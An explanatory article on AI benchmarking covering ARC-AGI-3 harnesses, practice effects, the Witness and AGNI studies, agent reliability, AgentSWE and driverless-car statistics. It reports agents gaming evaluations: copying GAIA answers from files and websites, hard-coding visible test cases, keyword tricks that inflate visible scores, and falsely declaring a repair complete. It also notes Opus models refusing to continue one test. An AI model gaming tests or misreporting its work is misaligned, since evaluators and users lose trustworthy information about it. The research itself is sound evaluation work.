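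An agent may score low because it misread the picture, inferred the wrong rules, chose the wrong goal or planned badly, and the score alone doesn't show which. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and the reasoning that accompanied each action. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The analysis prompted OpenAI to read the attempts of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which thought for a long time about each action and made little progress. OpenAI concluded that much of the confusion came from how the test handled the model's memory.

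Scores still rose quickly. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. On 24 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and finished five public games that no model had finished before. ARC Prize had time to test it only at its "high" reasoning setting, not the maximum. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

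ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the board and plan its moves. In a statement that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called the result a step change in how models solve unfamiliar games and how efficiently they learn to do so.

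The two setups use different harnesses, the software that passes observations to a model, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's "Standard" harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write in its replies. The "Provider Adapter" harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compresses the older part of the conversation when it grows long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the popular comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. On the Standard harness, the improvement is still large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

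### Harnesses built by hand

ARC Prize had been wary of harnesses from the start. A person who knows the games can put a lot of useful strategy into the software, and then the score partly measures that person's intelligence. In the extreme case, a harness can replay recorded human moves. ARC Prize published one that does this and scores 100% on the public games.

Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search and reorganise the record of its past moves. They developed it using three public games, and with it the model solved all three in about as many actions as people need. ARC Prize then tested the harness on the rest of the public games, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

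TR87, the game with the 97.1% score, was not one of the three games that the researchers had worked with, although The Decoder describes it as a known game. The harness therefore made a huge difference to one unfamiliar game and none to another. ARC Prize concludes that success with a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, but these two results show only that the benefit of a harness is very hard to predict.

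ARC Prize also takes the TR87 result as proof that models can read the grids well enough. *DiG-bench* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five. The comparison with Gemini's official 0.40% is crude, because the text versions lost some of the spatial logic and the official score also depends on how few actions the model uses. Still, such a large difference suggests that the grids were a large part of the problem for models of that generation.

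### Should a model keep its reasoning?

The most prominent dispute about harnesses concerns memory. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 grids, while some levels take a person about 50 actions.

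OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One, retained reasoning, keeps the private reasoning in the conversation. The other, compaction, replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text. (Some coverage set this 38.3% against Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 had earned its score on the harder semi-private games.)

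OpenAI has a good case that these settings belong in a fair test. Neither gives the model any knowledge about ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI trains its models with both settings and customers use the models that way, so a test without them measures an agent that nobody would deploy. The people in the baseline remembered why they had made their earlier moves, so an agent that forgets its reasoning after each action is at a disadvantage that has little to do with how well it learns.

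ARC Prize wanted a simple harness so that it could compare models on equal terms. If each company chooses its own settings, differences in the software can look like differences between models. ARC Prize also can't read the private reasoning that it passes back to the model. The foundation generally held that a truly general system shouldn't need special help with a new task.

The argument about special help applies much better to the Duke harness than to a general memory feature. The paper predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own systems, as step-by-step reasoning already had. Chollet more or less conceded the point. The Decoder reports that he welcomed OpenAI's findings. He said that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.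 ARC Prize will publish both results side by side.

ARC Prize's own tests of Astra on the semi-private games show how much memory matters. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up, and TNW reports 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". Keeping earlier conclusions evidently helped more than increasing reasoning effort. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run on the Standard harness.

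An operator who plans to run Astra with its memory features should look at the 99.9% figure. The 62.7% figure is more useful for comparing Astra with older models, but that comparison is imperfect because a model that takes better notes loses less when the harness discards its reasoning.

### How a published format loses its novelty

The second dispute is about what the models had practised. ARC Prize had the same problem with its two earlier tests. AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, and the winner of its first competition, in 2020, solved around 20% of the private puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version in the same format, came out in March 2025, and the best competition entry that year scored 24%. By July 2026, Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second.

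Both tests have private puzzles, but ARC Prize believes this protection failed. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The developer can repeat this process, perhaps for millions of puzzles. After so much practice, even a private puzzle that never leaked will probably resemble one the model has already solved.

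ARC Prize's evidence for this comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning model from Google. The test represents colours as numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain what the numbers stand for. The model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does, so its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. This doesn't show how much of its score came from training on that material, or whether Google targeted the test on purpose.

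The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones. This should prevent what ARC Prize calls task-specific overfitting, in which an agent learns the particular games it will face. It does less to prevent domain-specific overfitting, in which an agent practises on thousands of imitation games. Such an agent won't know the rules of a private game, but it may have learned that games in this format usually have an easy first level, that a small movable shape is probably the player, and that a matching shape elsewhere is often the goal. ARC Prize says it tries to discount gains from such practice, but it generally can't see what a company trained on.

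The jump from 1.5% for Opus 4.8 to 30.2% for Opus 5 made this question more pressing. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning, and noted that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained the model on similar games, since it developed Opus 5 after the full format became public. Anthropic has not explained the gain, and nobody has shown that it trained Opus 5 on such games.

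### Checking against a second set of private games

One way to tell the effects of practice from general ability is to test the same models on unfamiliar games in a different format. If they have become better at learning in general, their scores should rise on those games too. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, named and styled after a 2016 puzzle video game.

In Witness, the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. The path has to obey hidden rules. One rule might require it to keep two kinds of symbol apart. If a submitted path breaks a rule, the game highlights the cells where it went wrong. The private test has 17 games with 20 levels each. Models see the board as text and can't run code, but the harness keeps a list of recent attempts and provides a memory for their guesses about the rules. A run ends when the model fails a level.

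An automated pipeline creates the rules and levels, then tests them. It rejected 97% of the candidate levels because random play could solve them or they had too many solutions. For each rule, it also generates plausible wrong versions and makes sure that at least one level disproves each one. A model therefore can't finish a game using a rule that only fits the early levels.

The test uses ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula, but its human baseline comes from members of the research team, so absolute scores on the two tests aren't comparable. The important result is how much each company's model improved on its predecessor. The table gives ARC-AGI-3 scores on the Standard harness.

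| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 22.8% | 1.8% |
| Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6% | 11.3% |

On the first five Witness levels, which mostly teach the rules, Opus 5 scored about a third higher than Opus 4.8, and Astra a fifth higher than Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8, and Astra 8 times as high as Sol. If the newer models were simply much better at discovering rules, their Witness scores should probably have risen more. Part of the contrast comes from low starting scores on ARC-AGI-3, since even a small gain can multiply a score that is near zero. But Opus 5 also gained 29 percentage points over Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 8 on these Witness levels.

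Over all 20 levels, however, Opus 5 scored five times as much as its predecessor, and Astra scored more than three times as much as its predecessor. The later levels have larger boards, and their main difficulty is planning a path that obeys rules the model has already met. Astra finished 10 of its 85 runs, while Sol finished none. Much of the progress therefore seems to be in applying rules reliably after finding them. This is a real improvement, and practice on ARC-AGI-3 games does not obviously explain it.

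### What limits the models

Ning and colleagues also changed the harness and reran the same private games. The table shows scores on the first five levels for three models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Setup | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness harness | 30.6% | 22.8% | 24.6% |
| Raw grid instead of the text board | 30.3% | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| Minimal harness, similar to ARC-AGI-3's | 11.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
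| Harness that can run code | 68.1% | 59.9% | 48.0% |
| Same runs, counting only levels solved without code | 4.4% | 0.1% | 9.2% |

Replacing the text board in Witness with a raw grid of 64 by 64 cells halved Opus 4.8's score but barely changed Opus 5's. This suggests a third explanation for the leap on ARC-AGI-3, where models get only raw grids. Opus 5 may have improved there because it reads grids much better, which would mostly not show up with Witness's text board. The better grid reading could come from practice on ARC-like games or from general progress, and the experiment doesn't show which.

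The last two rows are a warning about harnesses that can run code. They roughly doubled the scores of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 and did even more for Opus 4.8, but the code did most of the work. In some cases it submitted several candidate paths in one turn and let the game pick out the right one. That is a sensible way to solve a puzzle if mistakes are free. It would be a poor way to learn how a chemical plant works. (The two Opus models also often refused to continue in this setup, so their scores rest on only two rounds of testing.)

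To separate finding the rules from using them, Ning and colleagues gave models the true rules in writing. They used eight easier public games and switched off extended thinking. Opus 5 scored 59.9% with no extra text, 63.6% with general advice of the same length, and 97.8% with the rules, so its main difficulty was working out the rules. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, went only from 8.0% to 10.1%, so it couldn't make much use of the rules. Two agents with low scores on new games may therefore need different remedies.

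### Practice or adaptation?

Guanghan Ning, who leads the Witness project, had already published results for Opus 5 in the summer, and The Decoder reports his exchange with Kamradt about them. (The Decoder's overall Witness score for Opus 5 is 43.4, while the later paper's is 30.6, so the two evidently come from different versions of the test.) Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same genre.

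Kamradt replied that a puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty, and that a poor result on one strange game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, even though Opus 4.8's total score was far lower. He is right that two games are too few to decide the question, and Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though they were much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3.

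Some evidence from outside these puzzles suggests broader progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, has models play the same board game repeatedly. In its early experiments, scores stayed roughly flat, well below an expert human's. Since Astra's release, the average score of leading models has been above the human median. This is only one game, but it has little in common with ARC-AGI-3.

Practising one kind of game may also improve a model's general ability. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 Witness games, then tested it on the private ones, whose rules did not appear in training. Its score on the first five levels rose from 2.1% to 5.4%, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. Practising a format can therefore more than double a score on private games with new rules, which is what critics suspect happened with the ARC-AGI-3 results. But the trained model also improved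 by an average of 4.1 percentage points on four tests of a different kind, such as deciphering invented codes and discovering physical laws, so some of what it had learned was useful elsewhere. A smaller model with the same training didn't improve even on Witness.

The evidence so far fits a mixed explanation. Astra learns new ARC-AGI-3 games about as efficiently as capable people do if it can keep its reasoning, and a purely memorised strategy would be unlikely to achieve that across 55 private games. But it solved only 23% of the levels in Witness, even with a harness that gave it a readable board and a memory. The setups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the 99.9% score is not a reliable forecast for other unfamiliar puzzle games.

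Witness won't stay unfamiliar either, because its format is now public and Ning and colleagues have released the 22 training games for anyone to practise on. Its pipeline can still keep the rules new by replacing the private games whenever developers catch up.

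## Software agents when a tool or folder stops behaving as expected

ARC-AGI-3 and Witness are deliberately strange, but people mostly give AI agents ordinary work, such as starting a server or summarising a log file, where a surprise may be as small as a read-only folder. *When Successful Strategies Fail*, by Janvijay Singh and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Microsoft, measures how much harm these small surprises do. Its agents are language models that type a command in a computer terminal, read the output and decide what to type next.

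### Breaking one assumption at a time

Each task consists of a written instruction, an environment with its own files and programs, and a grader, which is a script that checks the result. A successful run usually depends on conditions that the instruction doesn't guarantee. For example, an agent that saves its output in /workspace needs write access to that folder. The researchers might make the folder read-only without changing the instruction or the grader. The agent can still succeed by restoring write access, but it has to discover the problem first.

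Useful changes are hard to find, because many changes make no difference, as with some recolourings of the Monopoly board. Removing a program that the agent never uses does nothing, and removing the input data makes the task impossible. The researchers' automated pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), therefore starts from runs that worked. The language model GPT-5.5 does all the work that needs judgement:

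1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. It reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. These concern what the agent can observe, which tools it has, what it may do and how the environment responds.
3. It proposes changes that would each break an assumption, builds the promising ones and writes an adapted solution for each.
4. AGNI runs the original reference solution and the adapted one in the changed environment. It keeps the change only if the original fails and the adapted one succeeds.
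5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times with no hint of the change. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve real adaptation, and no attempt may try to cheat the grader.

The finished test has 345 pairs of original and changed tasks. They come from three existing collections: Endless Terminals (140 pairs), TB-Lite (118) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2 (87).

Some changes produce an obvious error. In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, normally with a standard command called nohup. AGNI added a script that blocks nohup. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified nohup as the problem and started the server without it. In another run, the same model kept trying nohup and never got the server working.

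Other changes produce no error. One task asks how many log lines contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI stored the logs in a different text encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspect, examined the raw bytes and got the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. GPT-5.5, generally the stronger model, also treated the zeros as suspect in one of its runs, but it repeated the search and reported them anyway.

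### The adaptation gap

An agent's adaptation gap is its success rate on the original tasks minus its success rate on the changed ones:

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

Singh and colleagues ran seven models five times on every task. The table shows each model's success rate before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
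| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

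Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every collection, and the ranking changed too. On the original Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 94.5% and Kimi-2.6 scored 92.7%, but on the changed tasks GPT-5.4-mini was almost 13 points behind. Someone who chose between them on the original scores would have picked the model that handles unexpected changes less well.

The gap in success rate can mislead on its own, because an agent that rarely succeeds cannot drop by many points. On Terminal-Bench 2, the gap is about 14 points for Mistral-Large-3 and 12 for Kimi-2.6, but Mistral-Large-3 lost two-thirds of its successes and Kimi-2.6 lost one-sixth. A ratio, like the one SAIL-ON used for its games, shows this difference.

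GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini ran at high reasoning effort, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran with reasoning switched off and still matched GPT-5.5 on the changed Endless Terminals tasks. More reasoning helped some models a lot, raising GPT-5.4-mini's score on those tasks from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored about four points lower at high effort.

### Telling the agent what changed

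An agent may fail a changed task because it never works out what is different, or because it can't deal with the difference. To separate these, the researchers made a third version of each task, in which the instruction states the change but gives no advice about it. If P_disc is the success rate on this version, then

share recovered = (P_disc − P_novel) / (P_base − P_novel)

Suppose an agent's score falls from 84% to 53% when the environment changes, but reaches 75% when the instruction discloses the change. The agent has recovered 22 of the 31 lost points, or 71%. On Endless Terminals, the actual average recovery was 71.7%, with individual models ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%.

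So the agents already had the skills for most of the changed tasks that they failed. But disclosing the change also shows an agent which feature of its environment matters, and saves it from spending some of its 32 turns on a plan that can't work. The share of failed tasks recovered this way therefore probably overstates how much an agent would gain from being more observant.

### From noticing to fixing

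The researchers also had GPT-5.5 read the runs on changed Endless Terminals tasks and mark how far each agent got: recognising that something was unexpected, diagnosing what had changed, or successfully revising its strategy.

| Share of runs that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised something unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |

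GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 detected problems equally often. After detecting one, GPT-5.5 nearly always found the cause and got past the problem, while Grok-4.20 often did neither. Grok-4.20 retried a failed approach in 41% of its runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5.

A task about pip, the program that installs Python packages, shows how an agent can stall between these stages. The agent has to repair a broken copy of pip, and AGNI added a setting that stops pip from looking for packages online. GPT-OSS-120B restored pip in two runs but found each time that pip still couldn't install anything. In one run it inspected the settings and removed the restriction. In the other it blamed an incompatible version of Python without checking and declared the repair complete.

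Agents that revised their strategy also succeeded more often when they had first diagnosed the problem. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 96% of these runs with a diagnosis and 68% without one, and Grok-4.20 succeeded in 64% and 20%. This seems to conflict with SAIL-ON, where agents often coped with changes they had not detected. Much of the difference is probably due to how AGNI selects its changes. It discards any change under which the original solution still works, so it would never test a change that an agent can safely ignore, such as the altered gravity in CartPole.

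The figures don't prove that diagnosis causes success, since a change that is easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix. The model that labeled the runs was also told what had changed and whether each run had passed, which could have influenced its labels in borderline cases.

### Training on changed environments

The researchers tested whether more practice at ordinary terminal tasks would close the gap by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 tasks. Their main method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task many times and reinforces the attempts that do better than the rest. A second method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. The table gives results on Endless Terminals tasks that were not in the training set. The last column is the success rate on changed tasks divided by the rate on original ones.

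| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original | Changed | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks changed | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, original and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| The same, with a label on every command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

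Ordinary GRPO training raised scores by about 21 points on the original tasks but only 4 on the changed ones, so the gap grew by almost 17 points. A likely reason is that the training never penalised models for failing to check their assumptions. A model gains nothing by learning to handle a folder it can't write to if every folder in training is writable.

The model kept about a fifth of its success rate under changed conditions both before and after GRPO, so the wider gap does not mean that it had become more brittle. The gap grew because its success rate under normal conditions had risen. With ECHO, the gap also grew, but the share of its success rate that the model kept almost doubled. A model that has learned to predict the terminal's output may be better at spotting output that doesn't fit, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

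Putting changed tasks in the training set worked much better. When AGNI variants replaced half of the original tasks, success on new changed tasks rose from 11.1% to 27.6%, with almost no drop on the original ones. Training on both versions of the same tasks worked slightly better. In the last row of the table, the model also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding the labels only after training raised success on changed tasks to 32.6%, and training with them raised it to 37.9%.

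Rewarding the adaptive behaviour directly was less successful. One version of the training gave extra credit when the model diagnosed a failure and then tried a new fix. The model learned to imitate adaptation without getting better at it. It diagnosed or revised soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and its success on changed tasks dropped to 25.1%.

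Even the best of these results are open to the same doubt as the high scores on ARC-AGI-3. The same pipeline produced the changes for both training and testing, so the model may have learned what AGNI's changes tend to look like. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, training on both original and changed tasks raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%. ECHO trained on original tasks alone came within about a point of GRPO trained on both, but the paper does not report how ECHO performs when its training also includes changed tasks.

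### Why the gap is not a failure rate

AGNI chooses its changes because they break a strategy that works, so a success rate of 53.4% on changed tasks doesn't mean that an agent will fail half its jobs in a real company. If 2% of jobs contained such a change, a 31-point gap would lower the overall success rate by about 0.6 points. Nobody has measured how many jobs actually do. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of AGNI's changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for whether they could plausibly arise in practice, but plausible changes may still be rare.

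The selection also affects comparisons between models. AGNI aims its changes at GPT-5.5's strategies, which should put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage. But it keeps a change only if GPT-5.5 overcame it at least once in eight attempts, which favours GPT-5.5. More than 90% of the other models' runs used the changed component, so those models did usually face the same obstacles.

The results may understate the problem in some settings. The test leaves out every change on which GPT-5.5 failed all eight attempts, and real systems presumably contain some of those. Each task also has only one change, whereas a software update can alter many things at once.

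None of the seven models is from Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed greatly between GPT-5.5 and Astra, so the gaps in the table could be out of date for the newest models. It is hard to say by how much without testing those models on the same pairs.

### Novelty or plain inconsistency?

Agents built on language models sometimes fail a task that they passed an hour earlier, even though nothing has changed. If an agent's true success rate were 60% on both an original task and a changed version, and it ran each five times, the original would still come out ahead by two or more runs (four passes to two, for example) about 17% of the time. Luck can therefore easily mislead an operator who tries one changed task a few times. Averaging over hundreds of runs largely removes this problem, so luck can't explain a gap of 31 points.

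Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured inconsistency separately. They ran 15 models on tasks from two benchmarks, five times per task. From GAIA they took 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they took 26 airline tasks with verified answers. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then

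outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks

With five runs, a task's consistency score is 1 if every run has the same outcome, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if only three do. Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time can therefore differ widely in consistency. An agent that always passes the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that passes every task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. An operator could safely give the first agent the tasks it always passes, but could not rely on the second for any task, because its chance of passing a given task five times in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

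On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which lists the results, the highest outcome consistency is 0.87. An agent with that score gave mixed results on somewhere between 14% and 20% of tasks. The lowest is 0.55, which means mixed results on between 47% and 70%. (An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous outcome, so a split of four to one looked as bad as a coin toss. Four readers spotted the mistake.)

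An agent can score well on consistency by failing most of the time. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 16.7% of the time, yet it is more consistent than ten of the other 14. Over the two years of model releases in the study, accuracy rose a great deal while overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run.

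The same study tested agents under changed conditions, and its results look very different from AGNI's. For each kind of disturbance, the researchers divided an agent's accuracy under the disturbance by its normal accuracy and capped the result at 1. When they renamed fields and changed data formats, all 15 agents scored between 0.82 and 1.00, most of them close to 1. The agents did about as well when tools randomly failed. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered scores more, to between 0.76 and 0.96.

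These results are compatible with AGNI's large gaps. When a field is renamed, an agent can often read the new name and carry on, and after a random fault it can try again. AGNI discards changes like these if the original solution still works. An agent can therefore be robust to ordinary disturbances and still do badly when a change invalidates its plan. Rabanser and colleagues note that their disturbances cover only some of the changes that deployed agents face.

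An agent's average score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. *ClawGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work with files and other resources in a simulated workspace, reports standard deviations of 1% or less in the mean score when a model repeats the same 50 tasks five times. The mean is stable enough to compare models, but a user can't rely on it to predict whether an agent will complete a particular task.

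The Princeton team also found that some agents had access to the answers. The folder for each GAIA task contained a file with the correct answer, and many agents went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team removed the answers and blocked the main sites before the final round of tests. An agent that looks up answers can appear accurate and consistent on published tasks even if it would do poorly on unpublished ones.

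### Unfamiliar applications

AGNI keeps the task familiar and changes one thing around it. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents in whole applications that most benchmarks ignore. Its benchmark, GauntletBench, has 100 tasks divided equally among five browser applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. A program grades the results. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent succeeded in 19.1% of tasks, while people with no expertise in the applications succeeded in more than 80%.

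The human result shows that the tasks don't require professional training, but the difference can't all be attributed to unfamiliarity. The tasks were deliberately chosen to require following events over time, reading diagrams and reasoning about three-dimensional shapes, and an agent that is weak at these would struggle in a popular application too. GauntletBench has no matching tasks in familiar software, so it shows that agents score low on unfamiliar work but doesn't measure an adaptation gap.

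### Agents tuned to visible examples

Companies now also ask coding agents to build other agents, for example one that translates scientific papers and preserves their layout. The company writes a description and supplies a few examples, and the coding agent works until the new agent handles those examples correctly. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the new agent also works on examples that the coding agent never saw.

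In ten of the benchmark's tasks, the builder starts from nothing. It gets a full written requirement and two visible cases, and can submit drafts for scoring on those cases. The evaluators then freeze the finished agent and run it on six hidden cases. These cover parts of the requirement that the visible cases leave out, so a builder can prepare for everything in them by following the whole document.

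Five models each attempted all ten tasks. Eleven of the 50 attempts finished with at least 90 points out of 100 on the visible cases. On the hidden cases, those 11 averaged 9.9, compared with 11.2 for all 50 attempts. The customer could therefore learn essentially nothing about whether the agent would work from a near-perfect visible score. In one of the 11, the model had written the two visible cases into the code.

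In 58% of the traced hidden runs, the delivered agent failed a basic validity check, usually because it crashed or ran out of time, so the low hidden scores are not all due to overfitting to the visible cases. Reading the code would not have revealed these failures. When a model graded the code without running it, agents that scored zero on the hidden cases got about the same marks as agents that scored above zero, excluding the weakest builder's agents.

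Another five tasks isolate overfitting better. In these, the builder has to improve an agent that already works, and the visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. The improvements averaged 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones. On one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made its agent sort cases into categories by keyword and follow a prepared plan for each category, which raised the visible score by 59.4 points and lowered the hidden score by 15.1. Gains would be somewhat smaller on hidden cases even without such tricks, because the evaluators freeze whichever version has the highest visible score, and that score tends to be partly due to luck.

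Luck also has a large effect on how well a build turns out. On a smaller set of eight tasks, the researchers had three models build each agent three times under identical conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's three attempts at extending a tutoring program called DeepTutor scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on hidden cases. The main comparison has only one attempt per task, so it can't rank the builders precisely. The gap between visible and hidden scores is better supported, because it also appeared when the researchers rebuilt all ten new agents with more time per case. In those rebuilds, the visible scores averaged 70.3 and the hidden scores 31.5.

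Tests that check too little can inflate a coding agent's score even when the agent can't tune its work to them. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, has agents repair bugs in real software and checks each repair with tests from the original project. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stricter tests and ran them on 11,041 previously accepted repairs by the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. In one case, 25 repairs had passed only because the original test never tried a password that wasn't stored as text.

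More examples helped the builders in *AgentSWE* only up to a point. On two tasks, going from no visible cases to two raised the average hidden score by about 30 points. Going from two to four made no difference on one task and halved the score on the other, though each average covers only three attempts. *AgentSWE* also tested telling the builder to write extra cases and run its agent from start to finish. The hidden score on the paper-translation task rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between attempts, and the score on the other task barely changed.

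## Driverless taxis and rare events on the road

Evaluators can run a coding agent on the same task hundreds of times and count its failures. A driverless taxi's most serious failures are deaths, which are rare and cannot be staged for a test. Traffic crashes in the United States kill roughly one person per 92 million miles driven, so a taxi company could operate for years without a death and still not know whether its cars were safer than human drivers.

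### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on any other. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

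p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a car gets through 300 roundabouts without a mistake, for example, we can be 95% confident that it makes mistakes at no more than about 1% of them.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. They took the rate for human drivers to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A driverless fleet would have to cover 3/(1.09/100,000,000), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

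A safe fleet can fail this test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would pass only 5% of the time. Even a fleet ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. With k deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√k of the estimate, so an estimate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

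### Software updates and new cities

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is almost exactly RAND's distance, but Waymo says it is still too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths.

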